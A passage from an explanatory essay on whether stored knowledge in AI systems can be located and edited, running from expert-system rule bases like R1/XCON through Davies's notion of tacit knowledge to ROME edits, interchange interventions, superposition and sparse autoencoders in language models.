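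Some researchers stopped separating stored knowledge from the procedure that uses it. Chandrasekaran's *Towards a Taxonomy Of Problem Solving Types* (1983) describes MDX, a medical system made up of small "specialists", each of which holds both its knowledge and its way of using that knowledge. The diagnostic part has a liver specialist, and the part that answers questions about patients' records may have another with different contents, so an engineer might have to correct a mistake about the liver in both places. But dividing know-how by its use can also limit what an edit disturbs, because the diagnostic specialists form a hierarchy. If the one for heart disease rejects a case, none of the specialists below it run, so a bad edit to one of them cannot affect that case.

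### Maintaining R1

The trouble these interactions cause in practice depends on the size of the rule base. The best-known case is R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. Digital let customers choose components individually, so most orders were one of a kind, and somebody had to check that each was complete and work out where its 90 or so components should go. *The Formative Years*, a 1981 account by R1's main developer, McDermott, describes how the program grew.

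R1's prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. By September it had about 750. McDermott remarks that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. A rewrite in 1980 cut the number of rules to about 500, but by December it had grown to 850.

Adding rules was as easy as the declarativists had hoped. For example, some customers wanted many nearly identical machines with an unusual layout. The developers added about 100 rules that changed working memory at the right moment, so that the hundreds of existing rules, which they left mostly unedited, would produce that layout. They were deliberately using the same kind of interaction through working memory that caused the unwanted email in the library example.

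Understanding the result was harder. McDermott says that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to make a rule base "convoluted", and the 1980 rewrite eliminated about 150 rules just by removing redundancy, generalising and simplifying. R1's rules also depended heavily on context they didn't state. As in the library, the system relied heavily on running the more specific rule first, and the developers grouped rules by subtask so that they could write each one assuming certain things about the state of the configuration.

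By 1987 the program, which Digital called XCON, had 6,200 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of them changed every year, or some sixty a week. That rate isn't evidence against rules as such, because Digital kept bringing out new products and a plain list of components would have needed constant revision too. It is more telling that XCON, while still performing satisfactorily, became so hard to change that Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. Two hundred and fifty rules make about 31,000 pairs, and 6,200 rules make about 19 million. An engineer has to know which of those pairs interact, although most never do.

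Other expert systems of the period had the same problem as XCON. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues write in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* that rules were very easy to add but that adding them "invariably affected the prior performance of the system". Their remedy, ripple-down rules, limits where a new rule can act, and adds rules without editing or deleting old ones. When the system gets a case wrong, an expert writes a correction, and the system attaches it to the end of the sequence of rules that led to the mistake, so it applies only when that same sequence has run. The system also keeps the case that prompted each rule. If a correction would change the answer for a stored case that the system already gets right, the expert must make the correction more specific.

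An expert in chemical pathology built a system called PEIRS in this way, adding about 2,400 rules at roughly three minutes each, without help from an engineer. It stayed in routine use for four years. The rules in PEIRS were no more separate in storage than those in XCON. The restriction on when each correction could fire, together with the check against old cases, kept the corrections from interfering with each other. However, a correction in one branch does not carry over to other branches that need the same knowledge, so it may have to be entered again, although Compton and colleagues found less repetition in practice than one might expect. The check also covers only the stored cases, so a new rule could still give a wrong answer for a future patient.

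### What applies the rules

An engineer who dislikes how the interpreter selects rules might write the selection policy as rules too. MYCIN did some of this, with "meta-rules" about which ordinary rules to prefer. According to one meta-rule, if the patient has had a bowel tumour, rules that mention the gastrointestinal tract are more likely to be useful in identifying the organism. Davis and King see no reason not to add rules for choosing among meta-rules, and further rules for choosing among those.

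However many levels of rules a system has, something that is not a stored rule has to apply the last one. A rule that reads "if a rule's condition holds, carry out its action" does nothing until something matches its condition and carries out its action. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in an 1895 dialogue in which Achilles keeps writing down extra premises for a Tortoise who accepts each one but still will not draw the conclusion. In a production system, the interpreter applies the rules. An engineer can edit the interpreter, since it is a program, but it takes part in everything the system does.

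The interpreter also helps determine what a rule does. In Davis and King's example of a small grammar, an interpreter that matches the left-hand sides of the rules generates sentences of the language, while one that matches the right-hand sides uses the same rules to recognise sentences.

Some know-how lies in the order of the conditions within a rule. MYCIN's developers put the conditions in order of importance, because MYCIN checked them in that order and asked the doctor for any information it lacked. Compton and colleagues point out that nothing in the rule base recorded this reason. Sorting the conditions alphabetically would have kept every rule logically equivalent, but MYCIN would have begun asking its questions in a peculiar order.

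### The chess program and its queen

In *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978), Daniel Dennett recalls the designer of a chess program telling him that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful for predicting the program's play, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "get the queen out early".

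A habit of bringing the queen out early could arise in a chess program that looks a few moves ahead and scores each position partly by counting the moves open to its own pieces. After both sides have advanced the king's pawn two squares, White's queen has four moves from d1 and would have thirteen from h5. If the program gives enough weight to this count and doesn't search far enough ahead to find the moves that chase the queen, it will tend to bring the queen out. Everything involved is explicit, including the weight, the counting procedure and the search depth, but the habit comes from how they work together in the opening.

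An engineer could still get rid of the habit. Lowering the weight would probably work, but would also change how the program uses its bishops and rooks. Adding a penalty for early queen moves would be more precise, though a large penalty might stop the program from capturing an undefended piece. No single item produces the habit, so the engineer couldn't remove it by deleting one. Ramsey's claim allows for such cases, but they show that even a symbolic program may have no entry for the behaviour one wants to change.

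### When deleting a rule is safe

If the interpreter ranks all the rules in a fixed order and always fires the highest-ranked one that matches, deleting a rule is guaranteed to alter only the cases in which it used to fire. For example, the repair rule never fires when an undamaged novel is returned. If that rule is deleted, working memory is still the same on the first cycle, so the same rule fires and makes the same change. Working memory is therefore the same on the second cycle, and on every cycle after that. By the same reasoning, adding a rule can alter only the cases in which the new rule fires.

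This guarantee depends on separate causal activity, meaning that most rules stay idle most of the time. Discrete storage alone would not give it, since dismissing one member of the voting committee could change any decision. With this guarantee, an engineer can record which rules fire in which cases and, after deleting a rule, check the cases where it fired.

The guarantee doesn't cover cases in which the deleted rule did fire, where behaviour may change in any way, as in the atlas example. One can't always predict from a rule's text which future cases those will be, because its condition may depend on facts that other rules have written into working memory. R1 typically took about 1,000 steps to configure an order, so one rule had many opportunities to change the facts that another checked. The guarantee also doesn't help with parts that are always active. The chess program's weight for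 counting moves is a single number, as easy to find as any rule, but it affects the score of every position, so no game is guaranteed to stay the same when it is changed.

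## Tacit knowledge as a shared cause inside the system

The chess program in Dennett's example plays as if it followed the rule "get the queen out early", although nobody wrote such a rule into it. The rule may only describe how the program plays. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares this kind of case to a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit a complicated set of equations that the cyclist needn't know. Alternatively, some part of the program may correspond to the rule and make the program play that way. An engineer could then change that part, which isn't possible if the rule is only a description.

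The philosopher Martin Davies worked out a middle position between storing a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it, and called it tacit knowledge. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if one internal mechanism is responsible for all the behaviour that the rule describes. (William Ramsey uses "tacit" differently, for what a whole system's dispositions supposedly represent.)

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

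The idea comes from a dispute about language. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers of English know grammatical rules that they cannot state. W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that many sets of rules describe the same sentences equally well. If speakers can't say which set they use, and every set fits what they say, it is unclear what would make one set, rather than another, the one that guides them.

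The same problem arises for machines. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, but they also fit the rule that slit pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. The network's answer to a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils might show that one of these rules is wrong, but it would not show what inside the network produces the answers. If two sets of rules agree on every possible picture, no picture can distinguish between them.

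Gareth Evans used a tiny language to answer Quine. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each of its 100 sentences joins one name to one predicate. One theory of this language states the meaning of each sentence in its own rule, which takes 100 rules. Another has a rule for each name, a rule for each predicate and one rule for combining them, which makes 21. Both theories give the same meaning to every sentence, so a speaker who understands the whole language fits both.

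Evans pointed out that the two theories still suggest different things about what goes on inside the speaker. If a speaker uses one internal state for the name "Anna" to understand all ten sentences about Anna, damage to that state should affect all ten and none of the other 90. A speaker with a separate state for each sentence could lose one sentence about Anna and keep the other nine. The two speakers should also learn differently. A speaker with a state for each word who learns a new name should at once understand it with every predicate.

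This answers Quine by looking at causes as well as behaviour. It doesn't distinguish every pair of theories, since two sets of rules might require exactly the same internal states, but an engineer would have no use for that difference.

### Davies's conditions

Davies developed Evans's answer into a general account, and in 1990 he asked whether neural networks satisfy it. He set three conditions, which Budding calls semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure.

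Semantic description requires that the system's inputs and outputs stand for something. We can then say that several inputs share a meaning, for example that they are all questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. Davies doesn't explain in detail what standing for something involves.

The main condition for tacit knowledge is causal systematicity. A process is causally systematic relative to a pattern if the system has "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in producing all the input-output pairs that share the pattern. In the table of capitals, the look-up routine helps produce every answer, so it is a causal common factor for the pattern that links countries to their capitals, although no row of the table states that pattern.

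Syntactic structure connects the other two conditions. Inputs that share a meaning must also share some physical property that makes the system send them to the same mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical form of the input, not to grammar. A mechanism can't respond to meaning directly, so the input's form has to trigger it.

Davies's standard applies relative to a particular pattern. The chess program's weight for counting available moves affects much more than early queen moves. It corresponds to a general preference for positions with more moves, so by Davies's standard the program doesn't tacitly know a rule about its queen.

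### The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate

Budding explains causal systematicity with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. Suppose it completes six sentences correctly, answering "Paris" for three differently worded sentences about the Eiffel Tower and "Berlin" for three about the Brandenburg Gate.

Suppose a network completes three sentences about the Eiffel Tower and three about the Gate. It might have one mechanism for all the sentences about the tower and another for those about the Gate. If an engineer changes the tower's mechanism so that it produces "Rome", all three answers about the tower change and the three about the Gate stay the same. Or the network might have memorised six separate pairs of sentence and answer. Changing one of the tower pairs then changes only that answer, so the network produces "Rome" for one wording and "Paris" for the other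 two. To change the answer for every wording, the engineer would have to find and change all three pairs.

The memorised pairs are functionally discrete, but none of the six is the tower's location, which is what the engineer wants to change. So a system can consist entirely of separable items and still be awkward to edit, because the items don't correspond one-to-one with the facts. With a causal common factor, there is one thing to change for each fact.

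A common factor may also cover more than the engineer wants. For example, the network might work out which city a monument is in and then pass the result to a mechanism that produces the word "Paris" for both the Eiffel Tower and the Sacré-Cœur. Changing that mechanism to move the tower to Rome would make the network place the Sacré-Cœur there too. The mechanism is also a causal common factor, but for a different pattern. Budding rules out such cases by adding that the factor for a fact should not be involved in other transitions, which brings it close to functional discreteness.

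### Why Davies excluded distributed networks

Davies denied that networks with distributed storage have tacit knowledge, because he thought they fail the condition of syntactic structure. He relied on Smolensky's networks, in which the code for coffee shifts with context. "Drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce somewhat different patterns of activation, and no pattern need be common to all the inputs that mention coffee. Davies concluded that nothing in the form of these inputs ensures that they go to the same mechanism, so the networks lack the causal common factor that tacit knowledge requires.

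Other philosophers of the time were content with this result. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard connectionist view, due to Smolensky, in which a set of classical rules describes an idealised part of what a network does. The rules don't explain what it does, because the network doesn't know them, even tacitly. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" view that allows for two systems, or two aspects of one system, one of which embodies the rules.

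However, *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, a 1998 paper in the journal *Synthese*, points out that Davies's exclusion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables, because neither has the right common factor. Yet a table that lists whole sentences has no answer for a sentence outside the list, while even Network A correctly judged "Cats have legs", which was not among its training examples. The paper proposes a modified condition and links it to the idea that one physical structure can underlie several dispositions. That condition might separate networks from tables. But if sharing a physical basis were enough to meet it, it would be of little help with repairs, because all of Network A's dispositions depend on the same 73 numbers and so would have the same common factor.

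### Budding's reply

Budding accepts Davies's account but argues that large language models can satisfy a weaker version of it. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A language model's inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by convention, so it meets the condition of semantic description.
2. Davies wanted inputs with the same meaning to share a form so that the network could recognise them and process them in the same way. Anything else that achieves this will do instead.
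3. A language model turns words into vectors, called embeddings, and words with similar meanings get vectors that lie near each other. Nearness can therefore do the job that Davies gave to identity of form.
4. If one mechanism mediates all the answers about a fact, a change to it should carry over to other wordings of the fact and leave unrelated answers alone.
5. Edits to real language models mostly have this effect.
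6. So there is some evidence that these models have causal common factors, and therefore tacit knowledge.

The evidence for line 5 comes from ROME, a method Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It rewrites an association in one feed-forward block. After a ROME edit, the models usually also gave the new answer to paraphrases, and most of their answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. In one example that Budding repeats, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin then generated text in which one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

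Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. The edits did not always carry over, and they sometimes changed unrelated answers. Either an edit had missed the common factor, or the network's common factors had no clear boundaries because the same units took part in several processes. A factor might also extend over several layers, some doing similar work, so a search for one layer would find only part of it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on whether the usual search finds the best place to edit.

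*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that newer methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced the side effects of ROME and its successor MEMIT. This makes the worry about unrelated answers less serious and brings edits closer to the pattern in line 4. But an edit with fewer side effects may not be changing something that was already in the model.

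### How far a change should spread

In Cursor's interview *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, Budding proposes a more demanding test. Suppose someone changes a model so that it places Paris in Italy. If it then treats the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower as Italian too, one might argue that it has some form of knowledge.

This test differs from checking paraphrases. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" are prompts about the same fact, while the answer about the Louvre follows from two facts, that the Louvre is in Paris and that Paris is in Italy. A system could have a common factor for each fact but no means of combining them. It would then fail the Louvre test, although by Davies's conditions it would have tacit knowledge of both facts.

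According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies held that tacit knowledge is cut off from inferences involving the other things a person knows. It is also inaccessible to consciousness, and people may lack the concepts needed to express it except in a tacit form. For such reasons, some philosophers doubt that it counts as knowledge. Budding leaves that debate aside, and in the interview she calls it a limited form of knowledge. An engineer who finds a causal common factor can therefore expect an edit to apply to every wording of a fact, but has no guarantee that it will apply to the fact's consequences.

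### Does nearness secure a shared mechanism?

Line 3 is the weakest step in the argument because nearby inputs can produce similar outputs by different means. A network with one input x and two hidden units is enough to show this.

activation 1 = f(x − 1)
activation 2 = f(1 − x)
output = activation 1 + activation 2

Here f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For an input of 1.1, the activations are 0.1 and 0, and the output is 0.1. For an input of 0.9, the activations are 0 and 0.1, and the output is the same. The two inputs are close together, but a different unit produces the output in each case. If an engineer removes the first unit, the output for 1.1 falls to zero while the output for 0.9 stays the same.

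Inputs that are far apart can also share a mechanism. The first unit alone produces the output for both 2 and 50. Both inputs are greater than 1, the point at which that unit switches on, while 0.9 is not. Whether two inputs share a mechanism depends on where such boundaries lie in the network, and the distance between the inputs is only a rough guide.

Davies's definition of a syntactic property may help Budding against him. Davies meant any physical property of an input that determines what the input causes. Being greater than 1 seems to qualify, and 2 and 50 share that property even though they are different numbers. In the same way, all the patterns for coffee might fall on one side of a boundary inside a network without sharing any activation. If so, Davies was wrong to infer from the changing patterns that no common mechanism could respond to them, and the condition of syntactic structure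 may not need weakening.

Davies's objection is also weaker at the start of processing in transformers than it was for the networks of 1990. In a typical transformer, a token begins with the same vector in every sentence, apart from information about its position. Sentences containing "Eiffel Tower" therefore share a form at the input, as long as the text splits into the same tokens. Their vectors diverge later, in the attention blocks. How near the vectors are to each other matters more in the later layers, and for inputs that describe the tower without naming it.

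Nearness is also a matter of degree, and words can be close without having the same meaning. The theory behind embeddings is that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, but words with different meanings, such as "Paris" and "Berlin" or the names of two monuments, can also occur in similar contexts. A network that treated all nearby inputs alike would confuse the Eiffel Tower with the Arc de Triomphe. Nearness gives some reason to expect a shared mechanism, but only an intervention can show whether there is one.

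### What counts as an intervention

In the 2025 thesis *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding approaches this question using James Woodward's account of causal explanation. On this account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. Such interventions, often called surgical, must affect Y only through X and must not coincide with another cause of Y. Many manipulations of X do not meet these conditions. For example, if a doctor gives a patient a new pill for a headache and also orders an hour's rest, the rest may cure the headache.

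The thesis uses surgical interventions to set criteria for finding causal common factors, then evaluates two methods that researchers have used on language models. It concludes that there is promising but preliminary evidence that at least one method identifies tacit knowledge.

Applying Woodward's account requires specifying X and Y. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a LessWrong post, criticizes interpretability researchers for often not doing this. According to the post, the claim that one component of a model causes it to be truthful raises the questions of what the well-defined intervention is and where truthfulness begins and ends. X and Y are easier to specify for an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location. Y is the model's answer when someone asks where the tower is, in any wording. X is whatever mechanism connected the tower with Paris before anyone edited the model.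 A surgical edit would have to change the answer by changing that mechanism.

### Finding a common factor or installing one

An edit can have all the effects listed in line 4 without doing this. For example, in the network that memorised six pairs, an engineer could leave every pair as it is and add an override that answers "Rome" if the sentence contains "Eiffel Tower" and otherwise uses the pairs.

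| What the engineer does | The sentence used for the edit | Other sentences about the tower | Sentences about the Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a shared mechanism | Rome | Rome | Berlin |
| Changes one memorised pair | Rome | Paris | Berlin |
| Adds an override to the memorised pairs | Rome | Rome | Berlin |

The override carries over to every wording and leaves answers about the Gate unchanged, just as a change to a shared mechanism would. But the network had no common factor for the tower until the engineer installed one. The override only required that the relevant sentences already share something it could recognise, in this case the words "Eiffel Tower". So when an edit carries over to paraphrases, that is good evidence that they have something in common at the place of the edit, which supports the condition of syntactic structure. It is much weaker evidence for causal systematicity,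 which concerns how the unedited model produced its answers.

Experiments suggest that ROME edits work more like the override. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited thousands of facts in three language models, one at a time with ROME and in batches with MEMIT. They then trained a single "mask", a list of positions in the edited weights to set to zero, so that the models would prefer their original answers again. On edits not used in its training, the mask restored that preference in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the method, and it typically removed less than a tenth of the weights in the edited layer. If each edit had simply replaced one fact with another, there would be no reason to expect one mask to undo edits to many different facts.

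The old answers must therefore have survived the edits in some form. Holmov and his colleagues' explanation is that an edit writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and attention in later layers picks this up at the expense of the original answer. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, the edited layer's contribution was about 35 times its usual size, though the increase in a Llama model was modest. The average probability that GPT-2 XL gave the answer rose from about 0.05 for the original facts to 0.87 for the edited ones.

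When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits still worked, so their conclusion that the mechanism is necessary for edits to succeed seems too strong. The test edits also involved the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask might do worse on other kinds of facts. But the experiment is strong evidence that most of these edits suppress an old answer rather than overwrite it.

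A smaller observation in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The paper looks at which token GPT-2 XL would favour at each layer if it had to answer there. For Elon Musk's birthplace, "South", as in South Africa, became the favourite at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer, "Germany", was already the favourite at layer 24. If the edit had only changed the content of an existing mechanism, the new answer should have become the favourite at roughly the same layer as the old one. The paper offers this single case as an illustration.

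As with Astra's repair of the looping model, even an edit that works perfectly may be weak evidence of where the original mechanism was. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads, the separate units within its attention blocks. An earlier method had identified 16 heads as the place where the model encodes truthfulness, and simple edits worked better there than at random heads. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen 16. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and editing any one of five of them made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning did. Those five heads can hardly each be the one place where the model encodes truthfulness. Truthfulness is a much broader target than a single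 fact, such as the location of a tower, so this result may not fully apply to editing facts.

None of this shows that the unedited models lack causal common factors. The old answers that came back in the mask experiment may well have come from a mechanism shared by all wordings of the fact, which the edit never touched. Language models also answer questions in wordings that weren't in their training data, so they can't be relying only on memorised pairs. A real model may lie between Budding's two diagrams, with several partly overlapping mechanisms for the same fact. Benz and colleagues found some sign of this with causal tracing, a method that damages the input and looks for the internal activations that restore the answer. Tracing three wordings about the Eiffel Tower led to layers 12, 16 and 20, which are close together but not the same. Imprecision in the method could also explain the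 differences.

Interchange interventions offer a better test because they leave the weights unchanged and use only values that the network produces. The Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes how researchers use them to check whether parts of a network play the roles of variables in a simpler causal model. An experimenter runs the network on a sentence about the Brandenburg Gate and records the activations at one location. The experimenter then runs it on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and replaces the activations at the same location with the recorded ones. If that location encodes which monument the sentence is about, the answer should change from "Paris" to "Berlin", however the two sentences are worded.

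Close to the last layer this swap will succeed trivially, because the network has already computed its answer. The experimenter can guard against this by using two different questions. Suppose the activations are recorded while the network processes "Which city is the Brandenburg Gate in?" and copied in while it processes "Which river runs through the city of the Eiffel Tower?" If the network now answers "Berlin", the experimenter has only copied a finished answer. If it answers "Spree", the network has used the copied value to answer a new question, as one would expect if that value was a common factor before anyone intervened.

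## How distributed storage can still have separable parts

An engineer who has found the mechanism behind an answer still needs to know whether changing that mechanism will disturb whatever else the same weights store. In a simple enough system, a little arithmetic can pick out the separate items even when every weight helps to store all of them. Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to do this in a network that stores items this way.

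### A memory with two weights

Suppose a memory has two weights. Each question has a key, which is a pair of numbers. To answer, the memory multiplies each number in the key by the matching weight and adds the two products. To store an item, we multiply each number in its key by the desired answer and add each product to the matching weight.

| Item | Key | Answer | What it adds to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
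| First | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Second | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Both together | | | (2, 1) |

With weights (2, 1), the answer to the first question is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the answer to the second is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. To remove the first item, an engineer subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from the weights, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). Both weights have changed. The first answer falls to 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, but the second is still 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

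Each item is spread over both weights and each weight helps to store both items, so this is distributed storage. The items are also functionally discrete, so they combine the two properties that Ramsey thought an earlier counterexample had failed to combine. It is less clear whether they have separate causal activity. When the second question comes in, the first item contributes 1.2 × 0.8 − 1.6 × 0.6 = 0 to the answer. Ramsey could say that this item isn't idle, since it adds 0.96 through one weight and subtracts 0.96 through the other. This objection matters for the argument about belief, but not for someone who only wants to edit the memory.

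The subtraction worked because the two keys have no overlap, meaning that multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives zero. Suppose the second key is (1, 0) instead, which overlaps with the first by 0.6. The weights (1, 1.75) now give the right answers, 2 and 1. If the engineer again subtracts (1.2, 1.6), the first answer falls to 0, but the second also falls, from 1 to −0.2. This drop of 1.2 is the removed answer, 2, times the overlap, 0.6.

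A better edit would have avoided this spillover. Subtracting (0, 2.5) also brings the first answer to 0, but it leaves the second at 1, because the second key is (1, 0), which multiplies the second weight by zero. Some methods for editing facts choose their changes on this principle. An edit that changes only one answer can become impossible when there are more items than weights. Suppose the original memory, with weights (2, 1), also has to answer a third question whose key is (1, 0). That key equals 0.6 times the first key plus 0.8 times the second, so its answer is always 0.6 times the first answer plus 0.8 times the second. Changing the first answer therefore changes at least one of the other two. An edit to the last layer of Network A would face a similar problem, since the network learned sixteen statements and only four weights and a bias feed its output.

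Ramsey's networks are not linear, so they also need not behave like the two-weight memory. In that memory, an item adds a fixed amount to each answer, whatever else is stored. In a nonlinear network, two items might each add 0.6 to the input of a hidden unit that outputs only the amount by which its total input exceeds 1. With both items in place, the unit outputs 0.2. Removing either one reduces the output to 0, and removing the other then changes nothing, so neither item has a fixed contribution to subtract. A network with hidden layers also computes its own keys, so an edit to an early layer may alter the keys that reach a later one.

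### When each item must have its own slot

If the two keys had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same weights, (2, 1), would have stored each item in its own weight. So whether an item has its own place can depend on how the questions are coded as well as on the weights. Wu (2026) works out when separate places become unavoidable in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*.

Wu considers a memory that stores independent items in cells, each of which can take a fixed number of values. Any combination of item values is possible, and the system must always be able to report each item correctly. If there are exactly as many cells as items, each cell has as many possible values as an item, and changing one item never changes more than one cell, then every item must have its own cell.

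The reason is easiest to see when each item is either 0 or 1. Suppose we change item 1, then item 2, then change item 1 back, then item 2 back. The memory goes through four different states and returns to where it began. Each step changes one cell, so any cell that changed must also have changed back. A single cell with two values can't produce four states, so two cells must have changed twice each. Neither changed twice in a row, because that would have returned the memory to an earlier state too soon. The two cells therefore alternated, which means item 1 used the same cell both times. Repeating the argument for other combinations of items shows that item 1 always uses that cell.

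Both limits are necessary. Suppose two cells store two yes-or-no items, with one cell recording whether the items differ and the other recording the second item. This code uses no extra storage and loses no information, but changing the second item means changing both cells, and neither cell alone reveals the first item. If a single cell with four values holds both items instead, changing either item changes only that cell, but the items share it.

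A system with spare cells might also avoid separate slots. It might put whichever item arrives second into a spare cell, so that an item's place depends on the order of arrival. But Wu shows that, for yes-or-no cells, separate slots are still unavoidable if each new item changes at most one cell and the order of arrival doesn't affect the final state.

An approximate version of the theorem holds for a memory without spare cells. If changing one item alters 1.01 cells on average, the memory's contents differ from those of some slot-by-slot layout in at most 3% of cells on average. One item may still have no slot at all. Suppose a memory stores 100 yes-or-no items in 100 cells. The first cell records whether items 1 and 2 differ, and each remaining cell holds the item with the same number. Changing one item then alters exactly 1.01 cells on average, but no single cell gives any information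 about item 1.

Separate slots are cheap to edit but can be slow to use. Suppose a system learns 24 yes-or-no facts one at a time, and must answer questions of the form "are all of these established?" about any group of them. It can store each fact once and read up to 24 cells per question, or it can also store the answers for groups of facts and read fewer. Wu gives the costs of one such design:

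| Cells read per question, at most | Bits stored | Bits that one new fact can change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 1 |
| 8 | 56 | 4 |
| 4 | 252 | 32 |
| 2 | 8,190 | 2,048 |
| 1 | 16,777,215 | 8,388,608 |

The first and last rows are the best possible for their number of reads. A system that has to answer quickly may therefore store a fact's consequences along with the fact, and an engineer who corrects the fact then has to correct the consequences too.

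Wu warns against treating a cell as a neuron, or a pass through a network as one read, and says that applying the theory to gradient-based learning would require a justified correspondence between the two. An ordinary training step can change every weight, which is very different from changing one cell per update. So the theorem gives no reason to expect slots in a trained network, but it doesn't rule out distributed items that someone could edit separately.

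Another of Wu's results shows the risk of editing such items without first reading the memory. In the code that records whether two items differ, setting the second item to 1 while keeping the first requires reading both cells. More generally, if a set of updates writes fixed values without reading the memory, and the system can apply them in any order without losing old content, then that content must be recoverable from cells the updates never touch.

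### More features than dimensions

In a memory with more items than weights, some items could not be edited cleanly. Many researchers believe that language models are in a similar position. They call it "superposition" when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the network encodes, such as whether the text is in French.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

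| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| The text is in French | (1, 0) |
| The text contains a date | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| A bracket is still open | (−0.5, −0.87) |

A later unit can detect French by multiplying the two activations by 1 and 0 respectively, adding the results, and setting any negative total to zero. French text alone gives 1. A date or an open bracket alone gives a total of −0.5, which the unit sets to 0, so this nonlinearity helps keep the features apart. If French text also contains a date, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the units for both features output about 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if features seldom occur together.

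Random directions tend to overlap less as the number of dimensions grows. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.04, so a network can represent many more than 768 features if a little interference between them is acceptable.

There are then too few units for each feature to have its own. In the example, the first activation goes up for French and down for dates and open brackets. Someone studying that activation alone would see it respond to three unrelated things, and setting it to zero would damage all three. The features themselves can still be separate, and an engineer who works with directions may be able to change one with tolerable spillover.

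### Masks over weights

In early searches for separable parts, researchers tried to identify which individual weights a task needs. Csordás and colleagues did this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). They kept a trained network's weights fixed and trained a mask, a list with a 1 or a 0 for each weight. The masked network uses weights marked 1 and treats the others as zero. Training rewards good performance on one task and discourages keeping weights the task doesn't need.

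The surviving weights are enough for the task, but other tasks may use them too. Csordás and colleagues therefore also inverted the mask, removing the weights it had kept and restoring the others. This comes close to directly testing whether the ability to do one task can be removed without harming another. If the selected weights serve only one task, the inverted network should fail at that task and still perform well on the complementary one.

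However, a mask can miss separable items. The two-weight memory has four possible masks, which leave the weights at (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0). None of them removes the first item and keeps the second, but subtracting (1.2, 1.6) from the weights does so exactly. If a search over individual weights fails, the items may still be separable along directions that combine many weights.

### Dictionaries of directions

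Sparse autoencoders look for directions in a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each activation vector from a few of them:

activation vector ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The d's are the directions, and the a's measure how strongly each is present. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and limits how many a's can be non-zero at once. Researchers hope that if the network represents thousands of features in superposition, with only a few present at a time, each d will correspond to one feature. Transcoders, a related tool, predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, also using a few entries from a dictionary.

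One known problem with these methods is feature splitting. A larger dictionary can replace one general direction with several that each cover a narrower range of cases. In the extreme, it could have one entry per training example, making it a look-up table. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared transcoders of two dictionary sizes, about 4,000 and 32,000 entries, on the same small language model. Of the entries in use in the smaller dictionary, 57% had more than one close match in the larger. The number of "features" therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

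The rebuilt activations also lose a lot of information. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, when other researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million directions, the model performed only as well as it had after 10% of its training. Transcoders can also learn to compensate for each other's errors. One set raised the small model's prediction error by about 0.2 when each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training. The error rose by about 3 when each received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, which suggests that they were not copying what the original blocks do.

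A perfect dictionary of activations would give an engineer directions for steering, but the engineer would still have to find which part of the weights produces or uses each direction.

### Splitting the weights themselves

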